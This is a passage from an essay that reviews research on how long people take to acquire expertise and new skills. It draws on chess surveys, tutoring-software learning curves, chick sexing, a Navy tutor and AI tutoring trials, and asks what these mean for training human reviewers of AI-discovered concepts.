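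The eight-second calculation also assumes that players never forget a pattern they have learned. Most people who study an opening once forget much of it within a few weeks and have to study it again. If every pattern needed ten separate looks, the total would rise from 111 hours to about 1,100, not counting the time it takes to learn to use the patterns.

Players also need time to find the patterns. Gobet and Simon fed CHREST thousands of grandmaster positions one after another, but a person who learns by playing sees a few dozen positions in a game that may last several hours. Each position differs from the one before by a single move. The 34 Argentine masters had spent an average of 6,727 hours playing or studying with others, well over half of their total. Players learn the common patterns early because they turn up in almost every game. After that, most of what they see is familiar, and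 the rare patterns that separate a master from an expert may appear once in hundreds of games.

### What a better teacher could remove

An AI teacher could probably save a learner the most time by finding the patterns to study. It could work out which ones the player lacks, supply a dozen examples of each and leave out everything the player already knows. Human coaches already do some of this, and the Argentine survey gives a rough idea of its value. In Gobet and Campitelli's analysis, players who had ever had a coach were rated 168 points higher than players with the same amount of group practice who had not. Ten times as much group practice was associated with a rating 243 points higher, so the difference associated with having had a coach was about the same as for nearly five times as much group practice.

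That almost certainly overstates the effect of coaching, since talented or keen children are more likely to get a coach. Four in five of the players had had one, and the others may have been unusual in different ways. When Campitelli and Gobet ran a similar analysis on players under 40, coaching was no longer a significant predictor, and only the number of chess books a player owned still was.

About two thirds of the players in the survey used databases of past games, and about two thirds used chess programs. Players who used databases had higher ratings than those who didn't, but using programs had no significant relation to rating. These are correlations again, and the programs date from before 2007. But the findings fit the idea that learners get more from a good selection of examples than from playing against a strong machine, which would mean that an AI won't teach people much just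 by being superhuman.

A teacher could also shorten the work of linking patterns to moves. A player who loses with a particular pawn structure may need many games to find out why, but a good explanation can give the reason in a minute. The player still has to practise until they can see the structure and think of the right plan without prompting. Software can similarly help with forgetting by choosing the best time for a review, but the learner still has to do the review.

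If the eight-second figure is right, no teacher can shorten that time, because it depends on the learner's memory. Learning 50,000 patterns would then take at least about 111 hours. Demanding practice is so tiring that most people can manage only a few hours of it a day. At four hours a day, with no days off, 111 hours takes four weeks, and the Argentine average takes seven and a half years.

### The dispute over deliberate practice

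The quickest master in Buenos Aires needed an eighth as many hours as the slowest, and psychologists disagree about why. In 1993 Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer argued that people differ in skill mainly because they differ in how much *deliberate practice* they have done. By this they meant activities designed to improve performance, which usually take effort and aren't much fun. They found that more skilled musicians had done more of it, and other researchers found the same in karate, football, hockey, skating and wrestling. Ericsson and his colleagues accepted that heredity might affect motivation and general energy, but they rejected inherited differences in cognitive ability as an explanation.

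Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* turned the idea into the "10,000-hour rule", which soon drew heavy criticism, as Vergano (2014) explains in *Are Malcolm Gladwell's 10,000 Hours of Practice Really All You Need?* Jarrett (2014), in *Exploding the 10,000 hours myth*, quotes the critics' conclusion that deliberate practice is necessary to explain why some people become experts, but "not even close to sufficient". The popular form of the rule is easy to refute, because if 11,053 hours is an average and some players need 3,000, no particular number of hours guarantees mastery.

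Practice and the things that usually go with it, such as coaching and owning chess books, explain a good deal of the difference between chess players' ratings, but usually less than half. Neil Charness and colleagues surveyed players in 1996 and found that hours of solitary study and the number of chess books owned together accounted for 59% of the variation in ratings. In 2005, with slightly different measures, they could account for 39% in one sample and 28% in another. Gobet and Campitelli accounted for 36% in Buenos Aires, using group practice and coaching.

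The remainder may have causes other than talent. Players misremember their hours, some have better coaches than others, and an hour of careful analysis does more good than an hour of distracted reading. The Argentine totals also include casual games, which Ericsson would not count as deliberate practice, so Gobet and Campitelli looked at solitary study separately. The spread was even wider, with one player becoming a master after 728 hours of studying alone and another after 16,120, a ratio of 22 to one. They also question whether games should be left out at all, because the players in Charness's survey rated tournaments as the most useful thing they did. Opponents often go through a tournament game together afterwards, and a weaker player can learn a lot from a stronger one.

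If practice is the main determinant of skill, ratings should vary less among players who have practiced more. Campitelli and Gobet sorted their players into nine groups of ten by hours of practice and found that ratings varied less in the groups with more group practice, but found no such pattern for solitary study. Nine groups are too few to put much weight on either result.

Three years after taking up chess seriously, future masters were rated about 80 points above players who never earned a title, though both groups had practised for about the same number of hours in those years. This looks like Campitelli and Gobet's strongest evidence against the practice view. But the masters had become serious younger, at around 10 to 12 instead of 14, and had already played a good deal before that. The two groups' total hours weren't equal, and the earlier hours may account for some of the lead.

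Starting age seems to matter too, however. Players who became serious earlier had higher ratings even after Gobet and Campitelli adjusted for total practice. About one in four of those who became serious by age 12 reached international level, compared with one in 55 of those who became serious later. The evidence for inborn ability is weaker. The only inborn trait Gobet and Campitelli tested was handedness. About 18% of the male players were left-handed or ambidextrous, compared with 10% of similar men who didn't play, but handedness was unrelated to the players' skill.

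### What the dispute changes for a forecast

Both camps accept that mastering a field takes nearly everyone thousands of hours. They disagree about why some people get there faster, which affects how an organisation should find or train reviewers. If Ericsson is right, the quickest players mostly practised better, and an AI that gave everyone excellent practice could bring many learners close to 3,000 hours. If the critics are right, part of that speed comes from the person rather than the practice, and the organisation would do better to look for fast learners. Either approach might cut the average time by a factor of three or four, but 3,000 hours at four hours a day still takes two years.

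Reviewers are also adults, and the figures on starting age are discouraging for anyone who begins a new field late. Late starters usually have jobs and families, which may explain part of their disadvantage. Over half of the players who became serious after 12 still reached the lower standard of 2000 points, the level of an expert, and reviewing a plan may not take a grandmaster's skill. If ratings rise by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in practice, then going from 100 hours to 1,000 gains as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so each early hour adds far more than a later one.

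The dispute over talent hardly matters for an expert learning one new idea, because it's about people who have spent years in a field. The time per pattern matters more, and it could be anywhere between the model's eight seconds and the 13 minutes that masters averaged. Suppose, for illustration, that a concept amounts to 100 new patterns. Learning it would take 13 minutes at the fast rate, so a laboratory could teach its reviewers a new concept every morning. At the slow rate it would take 22 hours, and they could learn about two a week if they did nothing else. We can't tell from chess careers which rate is closer, because nobody recorded when each player learned each pattern.

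## How much practice one new skill takes: records from tutoring software

When a student works through an algebra problem in tutoring software, the program logs each step, the skill it required and whether the student got it right on the first try. Researchers can use these logs, which have no equivalent for chess players, to count how many attempts people need to learn a particular skill.

Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, analysed 1.3 million such observations from 6,946 students. The 27 datasets came from mathematics, science and language courses, ranging from late elementary school to college. Students had usually read a text or heard a lecture before practising, but the typical student still got about 65% of first attempts right and needed about seven more attempts at a skill to reach 80% correct.

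### Counting attempts at a single skill

The amount of practice a skill takes depends on what counts as a single skill. Koedinger and colleagues use the term *knowledge component* for one skill or fact that a set of practice tasks trains. A *practice opportunity* is one attempt, with feedback, at a task that needs that component.

Finding the components can take some work. Multiplying first in 2 × 8 − 30 looks like the same skill as multiplying first in 30 − 2 × 8. But a student who works from left to right will get the first one right and the second one wrong, so the second probably needs an extra component, knowing which operation comes first. Researchers settle such questions by comparing different lists of components and keeping the one that best predicts students' answers. Koedinger and colleagues used only datasets whose list predicted better than both a list that treats every task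 as a separate skill and a list that treats all tasks as the same skill.

Their model assumes that a student improves along a straight line. Accuracy itself can't do that for long because it stops at 100%, so the model uses log odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A student who gets 80% of answers right has odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is 1.39. On the same scale 50% is zero, 65% is 0.62 and 95% is 2.94. The model is:

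log odds of a correct answer = (θ + θᵢ + βₖ) + (δ + δᵢ + γₖ) × T

T is the number of attempts that student *i* has already made at skill *k*. The first bracket is the starting level, which is the sum of the course average (θ), how far the student is above or below it (θᵢ) and how much easier or harder the skill is than others (βₖ). The second bracket is the slope, or the gain from each attempt, which is likewise the sum of an average, an adjustment for the student and an adjustment for the skill.

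The median starting level was about 65%, and the median slope was 0.09 log odds per attempt. One attempt therefore takes a student from 65% to about 67%. For a student already at 90%, the same gain is worth less than one percentage point. To get the number of attempts needed to reach 80%, divide the distance still to go by the slope:

(1.39 − 0.62) ÷ 0.09 ≈ 8.5

Koedinger and colleagues report a median of 7.24 attempts. They divided the distance to go by the slope for each of the 27 datasets and took the median of the results, which isn't the same as dividing the median distance by the median slope. For example, if three courses have distances of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 and slopes of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.09, their students need 6, 2.7 and 10 attempts. The median is 6, but the median distance divided by the median slope is 8.9. The mean across the 27 datasets was 12.27, so students in some courses needed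 far more than seven attempts.

### Different starting points, similar speeds

Students on the same course started practising at very different levels. The lower half typically got 55% of first attempts right and the upper half 75%. At the average rate of improvement, the lower group needs about 13 attempts to reach 80% and the upper group about four.

Koedinger and colleagues had hoped to identify fast learners and find out what made them fast, but they found that students learned at nearly the same rate. A typical student in the slower half needs 7.9 attempts and one in the faster half 6.9. Koedinger and colleagues suggest that some students start ahead because they had more practice before the course. In support, they cite a study of how quickly children and adults can rotate shapes in their heads. The two groups' learning curves match if the adults are assumed to have had about 2,000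 more attempts.

If that's right, it favours Ericsson's side of the dispute about talent, and the evidence comes from logged attempts, whereas the chess surveys relied on hours that players remembered. Learning rates differed much more between skills than between students. In a typical dataset, the spread of learning rates between skills was about as large as the average rate, so students picked up some skills two or three times as fast as the average and barely improved on others. For anyone planning to teach a new concept, how hard the concept is probably matters more than who is learning it.

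Two later studies found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, used records from over 15,000 students and six topics in MATHia, a mathematics tutor made by their employer, Carnegie Learning. Students' starting levels again varied widely, while their learning rates varied little. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* applied the same kind of model to college chemistry and found nearly parallel learning curves.

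The average slopes in MATHia were much steeper, though, at 0.16 to 0.48 log odds per attempt. With Simpson and colleagues' estimates, the formula gives about eight attempts to reach 80% in the slowest topic and about one in each of two others. In one topic, the average student started above 80%. The estimates of starting levels were imprecise, and the researchers warn that their model is new and needs more testing. Still, seven attempts seems to be typical of certain courses rather than a constant of human learning.

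### Two objections

In *Critique of Paper*, Justin Skycak, who has taught mathematics to unusually advanced school students, objects to the conclusion about learning speed. He points out that the starting level is the level after the lecture or reading, so it includes whatever the student learned from them. Suppose one student gets 75% right after an explanation and reaches 80% in three or four questions, while another starts at 55% and needs 13. Most teachers would say the first student learns faster. But they gain about the same log odds per question, so the model gives them the same learning rate and attributes the whole difference to their starting levels.

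This is a strong objection, because the data can't show how much of a student's starting level came from the lecture and how much from earlier practice. Skycak's main example is weaker. He mentored a boy who got the top mark in an advanced calculus exam after solving about 400 problems, while students in Skycak's class solved about 4,000 and averaged 3.6 out of 5. But the boy had talked about mathematics with Skycak for an hour a week for three years beforehand, and nobody measured what he learned from that.

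Skycak also says that students at the 75th percentile gain twice as much in log odds per attempt as those at the 25th. That is hard to reconcile with Koedinger and colleagues' figures of 6.9 and 7.9 attempts, which differ by only 14%.

The other objection is about which attempts the model uses. Students differ greatly in how often they practise a skill. In one dataset, 16% of the practice sequences accounted for 80% of the observations. If people improve quickly at first and then level off, a straight line through someone's first five attempts will be steeper than one through 300 attempts by the same person. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) refitted the model to see how much this mattered. They had access to 26 of the 27 datasets and could run their main comparison on 20. When they used only each student's first ten attempts at each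 skill, the estimated variation in learning rate rose by a median of 118%, while the variation in starting levels hardly changed. The median slope also rose, from 0.088 to 0.126.

At the steeper slope, a student who starts at 65% needs about six attempts. If Lee and colleagues' median spread between students, a standard deviation of 0.025, is increased by 118%, a student one standard deviation faster than average would need about four attempts, and one equally far below average about 11. This rough calculation mixes medians from different datasets, but it suggests that learning speed could matter nearly as much as the starting level, which Koedinger and colleagues' figures seemed to rule out.

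Lee and colleagues don't claim to have shown that students learn at very different speeds. The first ten attempts are also a biased sample, because the software often moves successful students on early while strugglers keep practising. How much learning speeds differ is still an open question. But neither objection much changes the typical number of attempts a skill takes, which is the main thing needed to forecast teaching time.

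### What carries over to a reviewer

The 65% figure may be the most useful one for a reviewer. It means that people who have met a course's requirements and had the skill explained to them still get about one answer in three wrong. A reviewer who has only read an AI's explanation of a new concept is in roughly the same position. Paulo Carvalho, one of the researchers on the 2023 study, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *The myth of the fast learner* that students who work actively tend to do better than those who only read.

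But 80% is a low standard for someone whose job is to catch dangerous plans. The same formula gives about 26 attempts to go from 65% to 95%, and people may need more if their progress levels off. When Lee and colleagues fitted the model only to practice sequences longer than ten attempts, the average slope was close to zero in four of the nine datasets they could use. Many of those students were probably either struggling or already good at the skill, so this doesn't prove that everyone stops improving, but it casts doubt on extending a straight line beyond the first ten or so attempts.

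The count is also for one component, which The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner* describes as a "rather tiny increment of learning". A concept can contain many components. Someone who learns that germs cause disease has learned one fact, but to judge a plan for stopping an epidemic they also need to know how particular germs spread, which measures stop the spread, and how to tell from the data that a measure is failing.

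School subjects also have advantages that a concept found by an AI may lack. Teachers have explained fractions for centuries, and the researchers could use records from earlier students to refine their lists of skills. When Koedinger and colleagues fitted their model with less accurate lists, the estimated learning rate fell. The first people to learn an AI's concept would have no earlier students to benefit from. The AI could divide the concept into components itself, but nobody would know whether the division suited human learners until some people had tried to learn those components.

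Feedback may be harder to replace. The software in these studies marked answers immediately, offered explanations and made students see the correct answer before moving on, which requires someone to know the correct answer. A physicist who is learning to judge detector designs can check each guess against a simulation. But when a reviewer is learning to judge whether a plan will still be safe in ten years, the only feedback available may come from the AI that proposed the plan, and the reviewer could learn through practice to agree with the AI's mistakes.

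Practice without these advantages can be much slower. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* reports that in records of music lessons in Chinese schools, students' accuracy rose from 65.6% to 72.7% over thirty repetitions, mostly in the first ten. They gained about 0.011 log odds per repetition, an eighth of the median in Koedinger and colleagues' datasets, where students began at almost the same accuracy. The comparison is loose, because singing or playing a song again isn't the same as answering a new question about one skill, but it shows how much the rate of learning can depend on the kind of practice.

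Reviewers may have an advantage over students because experts often start higher. If a physicist can already answer 75% of questions about a new idea after one explanation, the formula predicts about three more attempts to reach 80%. For a novice who starts at 20%, it predicts about 31. Nobody has tested whether the same slope holds for someone who starts that low. None of these students did, since they had met the prerequisites.

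### From attempts to hours

The records count attempts, so the hours depend on how long each attempt takes. A short question with immediate marking might take three minutes, and seven of those take 21 minutes. Judging whether a proposed experiment has a hidden flaw might take an hour, including the time to go over the answer, and seven of those fill a working day. The formula, with a slope of 0.09, gives these times for other starting points and standards:

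| Accuracy at the start and the end | Attempts | At three minutes each | At an hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to 80% | 3 | 10 minutes | 3 hours |
| 65% to 80% | 8.5 | 26 minutes | 8.5 hours |
| 65% to 95% | 26 | 1.3 hours | 26 hours |
| 20% to 95% | 48 | 2.4 hours | 48 hours |

Researchers have measured training time directly for some skills. *Cost of simulation-based mastery learning for abdominal ultrasound* reports on 24 trainees who practised on a simulator, aiming to score at least 85% of the maximum twice. The 85% threshold was the median score of a group of experts. Within the four weeks allowed, 21 of the 24 reached this standard, taking a median of seven attempts and 2 hours 38 minutes, or about 23 minutes per attempt. Their total times ranged from 1 hour 20 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes.

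An ultrasound examination uses several skills at once, such as moving the probe and recognising an organ on the screen. Combining skills in this way can shorten the practice needed for a concept with many components. Suppose a concept has 20 components and each needs seven attempts. Practising them separately takes 140 attempts, which is seven hours at three minutes each or 140 hours at an hour each. At four hours of demanding practice a day, 140 hours takes five weeks without a day off. If every hour-long task exercises five components, the total falls to 28 hours, or one week. A good teacher would choose tasks that combine components, though a learner who gets a task wrong may find it harder to tell which component was missing.

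These totals don't include the practice needed to keep a skill. *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* reports that students who had to reach a higher standard before moving on forgot less, but their advantage shrank with time. A reviewer who first needs a concept months after learning it will probably have to practise it again.

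## Training methods that shorten the road to expertise

Chess players come across most of their patterns by chance, so part of the time they report is due to unsystematic learning. In a few fields, people have worked out what experts recognise and taught it directly, and the learning time then fell from years to months, or in one small case to a minute.

### A minute's instruction in chick sexing

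Egg producers want to keep female chicks and avoid feeding males, but obvious differences such as the rooster's comb appear only about a month after hatching. Before that, the best sign is a bump the size of a pinhead, called the bead, inside the chick's vent. Professional sexers open the vent with their fingers, look for about half a second, and sort up to 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. The skill was said to take years to learn. The psychologist Irving Biederman studied a set of published photographs on and off for almost two decades without seeing what separated the males from the females.

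For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each photograph that mattered. Once they knew where to look, the difference was simple. A male's bead bulges outwards, while a female's is flat or curves inwards. They put this on a page of instructions with a few sketches, which took about a minute to read.

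To test the page, they showed 18 photographs, nine of each sex, to students and staff at two universities who knew nothing about chick sexing. Everyone first guessed the sex of each chick. The volunteers at one university then read the page, and both groups sorted the same photographs again in a different order, without being told which of their answers were right. Those who had read the page improved from 60.5% correct to 84%, while the 16 who hadn't fell from 59% to 54%. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, got 72%.

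The professionals did badly partly because the photographs came from a guide to rare and difficult types. Weighting each type by how often it occurs raises their score to 84% and the instructed beginners' to 90%. With a live chick, a sexer can also squeeze an ambiguous bead and watch it change shape. The curve was so hard to see in one photograph that all five professionals got it wrong. The best evidence that the beginners had learned something real is that, after reading the page, they found largely the same pictures hard as the professionals did. The correlation between the two groups' difficulties rose from 0.21 before reading to 0.82 afterwards.

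The experiment has limitations, though. Biederman and Shiffrar worked out the rule from the same 18 photographs they used in the test, so it may work less well on new ones. They retested people within minutes of teaching them the rule and did not test them again later. They also concede that their beginners could hardly have matched the professionals in a hatchery, because the job requires skill in handling chicks too.

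The professionals' accounts of their training show why it took years. They had needed 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy, then two to six years to reach their best, above 99%. None remembered seeing a simple diagram of the bead. They had learned by sorting live birds, which an expert then checked, and they talked about learning "types". One counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were over 1,000.

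Chick sexers spent most of their later years of learning on very rare types. In a survey of 10,000 chicks, one kind of bead appeared in only 0.58% of the males, so a sexer handling 1,000 chicks an hour would see about three. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types would teach them much faster. They didn't test the album, but it would let learners study rare types without waiting for them to turn up. Chess players have the same problem with uncommon patterns, which can take hundreds of games to appear.

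The bead rule was quick to teach partly because it relies on a kind of contrast that people notice easily. A bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, whereas people judge lengths and degrees of curvature slowly and inaccurately. Biederman and Shiffrar give a second example, from military training. Of the seven tanks they illustrate, only the Warsaw Pact ones have a turret with a completely rounded rear, so that one feature is enough to pick them out. Rules that combine several independent features are extremely hard to learn. If an AI's concept comes down to one visible contrast, a reviewer might learn it in minutes, but a concept that depends on weighing dozens of faint signals would take far longer.

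### The Navy's Digital Tutor

Chick sexers make the same simple judgement over and over, but a technician who looks after a ship's computer network has to find faults that might lie in the hardware, the software, the security settings or another technician's last repair. In 2005 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, set out with the US Navy to train such technicians in 16 weeks. They built software called the Digital Tutor to do this, and *A Digital Tutor for Accelerating Technical Expertise* (Fletcher and Casebeer, 2014) describes it in detail.

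The developers began by watching and interviewing the technicians their colleagues considered the best, to find out what they knew. They also auditioned well-known specialists as one-to-one tutors, chose 24, and built software that copied how they taught. The software explained an idea, then immediately had students apply it to a realistic fault on the same systems that ships use. It tracked every step the student took but never gave the answer or a direct hint. If students got stuck, it reviewed what they already knew and asked them why something had or hadn't happened. It often asked them to explain correct answers too.

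Everyone spent the same time on each part of the course, and quick students got harder problems. Morrison and Fletcher (2012) report in *DARPA Digital Tutor* that students had five to six hours of tutoring and two hours of instructor-led study hall a day. At five days a week, that comes to 560 to 640 hours over the course.

In spring 2012 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that DARPA had hired to assess the course, compared 12 sailors who had just finished the Digital Tutor, 12 who had just finished the Navy's 35-week classroom course, and 12 experienced technicians whom the assessors had chosen as highly capable. For two and a half days the sailors worked in teams of three on faults taken from 20,000 requests for help that ships had sent ashore. They also took a written test and, among other exercises, looked for security violations planted in a network.

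| | Digital Tutor | Classroom course | Experienced technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or experience | 16 weeks | 35 weeks | 9.1 years on average |
| Faults solved, out of those attempted | 104 of 140 (74%) | 33 of 87 (38%) | 52 of 101 (51%) |
| Attempts with an unnecessary step | 26% | 55% | 51% |
| Attempts that left a harmful change behind | 14% | 33% | 41% |
| Written test, out of 349 points | 238 | 133 | 105 |
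| Security violations found and corrected | 44% | 45% | 69% |

The Digital Tutor's graduates also solved three of the hardest faults, and the other teams solved none.

Still, the comparison with sailors who had nine years of experience makes the course look better than it should. The faults came from requests that ships' technicians had sent ashore because they couldn't deal with them, so the test was full of problems that experienced technicians find hard. The experienced sailors would probably have done better on a sample of everyday work. Fletcher and Casebeer acknowledge that the written test favoured people fresh from a course. The experienced sailors did better on security, although the difference wasn't statistically significant with four teams in each group.

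The main test on troubleshooting treats 420 problem scores as independent, though only 12 teams produced them. The lead in faults solved is so large that it probably isn't chance, but the reported p-values make it look more certain than it is.

The classroom course is a fairer comparison for the Digital Tutor's sixteen weeks of training than nine years' service, because sailors don't spend all nine years practising on difficult faults. The Digital Tutor's graduates solved nearly twice as large a share of the faults they attempted as the classroom students did, after less than half as many weeks of training. Some of this difference comes from the choice of material, since the classroom course covered more topics in less depth.

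The software itself may have mattered less than the teaching it copied. In an earlier assessment, students who had learned mainly from the human tutors also did much better than sailors with an average of seven years' experience. Students who used the finished software scored slightly higher than the human-tutored students on the parts of the written test that both groups took, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The software made this kind of tutoring available to more people.

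Nobody seems to have measured how long the skill lasted. The graduates finished in March 2012 and took the tests within weeks, and Fletcher and Casebeer report no later retest. They also describe an 18-week version for unemployed or underemployed veterans, which 97 of 100 finished. They say nearly all of those who looked for work found it, at an average of $65,000 a year. That suggests graduates could do the job, but there was no comparison group, and the organisers picked the 100 from more than 800 people who completed a demanding application.

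Two older military projects had similar results, according to the same paper. Guided practice on a system called Sherlock for 20 to 25 hours improved Air Force technicians' handling of difficult, rare faults about as much as four years on the job. Like the proposed album of chicks, Sherlock concentrated on cases that a worker would otherwise wait years to see. Two days with a sonar trainer called IMAT multiplied the area a submarine could effectively search by 10.5. Fletcher and Casebeer describe each project in only a sentence or two, so these figures are weaker evidence than the Digital Tutor's.

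### What the trainers already had

The trainers in these cases could find out what to teach because a human expert already knew it. Carlson could circle the bead, and the Navy could interview its best technicians. The trainers also had plenty of examples, from a hatchery's daily output to 20,000 requests for help. And they could check answers quickly. If two sexers disagreed about a chick, they cut it open, and technicians could see whether a repaired network worked.

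When only an AI has a concept, no human expert can tell learners what matters. The AI may be able to produce as many examples as anyone wants, but in some fields nobody else could check the answers.

Seven years passed between the start of the Digital Tutor project and the test of the finished course, and DARPA spent $35.5 million on it. Students then needed 16 weeks to take the course. If every new concept needed that much preparation, a course would be out of date before its first class graduated. An AI that writes the course itself could remove much of that delay. This is a better reason to use AI as a teacher than the hope that people will learn faster from it than from a good human tutor.

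### An AI tutor in school mathematics

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial of LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model trained to teach. Google and Eedi, whose mathematics platform hundreds of British secondary schools use, ran the trial in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools.

The platform offered help whenever a pupil got the first question of a short unit wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a hint written in advance for that particular mistake, and the other 74 to chat online with a tutor. For each chat, they also randomly chose whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them for a tutor to approve, edit or replace before the pupil saw them. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, wrote messages and supervised LearnLM.

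They approved 74% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, and a later check found five factual errors and nothing harmful. They most often edited drafts because of the pace, as LearnLM tended to keep asking probing questions after pupils had the answer and wanted to move on.

| | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right at the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
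| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The two rows measure different things. Over nine in ten pupils could answer a question they had just discussed with a tutor, but only about two in three, at best, could answer the first question on the next topic. Finishing a task with help is much easier than learning from it, so a reviewer who can follow a plan while the AI explains it may be no better prepared for the next plan.

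On that harder measure, pupils did 5.5 percentage points better after a chat with LearnLM than after one with a human tutor. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4, and the researchers put the probability that LearnLM was really better at 93.6%. In the model of practice from tutoring software, students typically gain 0.09 log odds per attempt. At that rate, going from 60.7% to 66.2% is equivalent to two to three practice attempts, and LearnLM's lead over written hints is equivalent to nearly five. This conversion is rough because it borrows a slope from other courses, but it suggests that a well-supervised AI tutor is about as good as a skilled human one, or somewhat better, and doesn't multiply the speed of learning.

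The trial also can't show how much pupils remembered later. A pupil might have had LearnLM for one chat and a human for the next, so the researchers couldn't separate the two tutors' effects over several weeks. The conditions were also favourable, because the platform gave LearnLM the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misunderstanding behind it. The report cites other trials in which AI tutoring without such safeguards harmed learning. The supervisors could catch LearnLM's mistakes because they knew the mathematics, but no human could supervise an AI this way while it taught a concept only it had.

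### Explanations that impressed the wrong judges

In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested a situation closer to a reviewer's, in which a program worked out a strategy and language models then explained it to people. A machine learning system is "ultra strong" if its explanations measurably improve people's performance on new problems, compared with studying examples alone.

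The strategy was to choose the most informative test. Volunteers saw a diagram of an electrical circuit with exactly one broken part and had to decide where to connect extra power to learn the most about the fault. The best test splits the possible locations in half. With eight possible locations, a test that separates four from four yields one bit of information, the most any yes-or-no test can yield. A test that separates one location from the other seven yields 0.54 bits on average. Each choice earned a score based on the average information it would yield, scaled so that the best available test scored 1.

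The program learned the strategy from example circuits as a set of logical rules. Some language models put the rules into plain English, and others scored the explanations. The researchers read the highest-scoring quarter and chose which to use. Some of these ignored the structure of the circuit and were wrong, so the researchers had to reject them.

Of the 144 volunteers whose results were analysed, 40 studied the examples alone, 62 also read the models' explanations and 42 read short explanations by a human expert. All got feedback while learning. They then answered 15 questions, some about circuits and the rest about finding a blockage in water pipes or a number in an ordered list, which call for the same strategy as the circuit problems. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly on any of the problems.

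Yet the language models had scored these explanations above the hand-made ones that had taught people successfully in earlier experiments. High scores from a language model are therefore a poor sign that an explanation will help a person, which matters for anyone hoping to improve AI teaching by having models grade it.

The expert's short explanations seem to have helped the volunteers who did best on their first question. Among these 56 people, those who read the expert's explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than either of the other groups. This was an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it needs repeating. Ai and colleagues suggest that the expert went straight to the rule for choosing a test, while the models wrote longer, tidier explanations that took more effort to read than the problem took to solve. Their suggestion fits the account of working memory from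 the chess experiments.

The volunteers were online and anonymous, the lesson was short, and newer models have replaced the ones that wrote the explanations. The explanations were also fixed text, so the volunteers couldn't ask questions. A current model might well do better in conversation, but this would need to be tested on people.

Feedback probably matters as much as the explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI advice, comparing the person and the AI together with whichever did better alone. Only ten of the studies told people the correct answer after each case. The pair did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations (interval 0.11 to 0.48) when people got explanations without the answers, and better by 0.30 when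 they got both, though the second interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between them may explain the pattern.

A good joint score may not mean that the person learned much, either. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case results, people learned to side with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals. That skill is useful for most work, but reviewers who have only learned when to agree with the AI can't catch its mistakes.

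### Quizzing the learner on a machine's concept

Kim and colleagues propose using a language model as a tutor and describe how to test whether the learner has learned. They treat a concept as a function that takes an input, and sometimes the model's output as well, and returns a label, such as whether the model would rate a given answer as good. The learner discusses the concept with the model, looks at examples and takes quizzes that the model writes to find gaps in the learner's understanding. The learner then predicts the labels for new cases, and the researchers compare those predictions with the model's actual labels. For instance, someone might discover that a model rates flowery language highly and use this to predict how it will rate answers they've never seen. If nobody can obtain the labels, Kim and colleagues would measure results instead, such as whether a chess player's rating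 goes up.

This method would recreate two of the conditions that made the Digital Tutor possible, because the AI can supply new examples and mark the learner's answers immediately. It would also measure teaching time directly. But the test can be long, because showing with 95% confidence that a learner is right at least 95% of the time requires 59 correct answers in a row on new cases. Testing alone would take about three hours at three minutes per case, or more than a week of full-time work at an hour per case.

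A more serious problem is that when the AI grades the practice answers, even a reviewer who learns perfectly will miss what the AI misses. Reviewers would also need practice on cases where the answer comes from another source, such as a measurement or an experiment.

The tutor may not know its own concept well enough to explain it. Kim and colleagues admit that models have little insight into why they do well or badly, and compare them to native speakers who produce perfect sentences but can't state the rules of their grammar. The chick sexers were similar. They had spent years matching types, and it took two outsiders to reduce most of the skill to one page. Kim and colleagues hope that the learner's questions will help both tutor and learner find the rule.

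Testing all this would be expensive, because each conversation goes differently and learners vary in what they already know. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as the learners in early trials. That could save a lot of money, but it needs care. The volunteers described earlier gained nothing from highly rated explanations, and a model may likewise rate an explanation as useful when it wouldn't help a person.

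Their paper is a proposal with no experiment, though parts of the idea have some evidence. The LearnLM trial tested tutoring by conversation, on topics that the supervising teachers already understood. Schut and colleagues taught human experts concepts from a machine, using example positions and no conversation. A full test would need a tutor that converses about a concept no human teacher has, and would then give learners new cases with answers that don't come from the tutor.

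## Grandmasters taught concepts taken from AlphaZero

An experiment in chess is probably the closest anyone has come to that test. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

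### From a plan to a list of weights

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For a given position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. The search then plays out many lines of moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that explain a whole plan, such as a regrouping that takes several moves, so they used both the network and the search.

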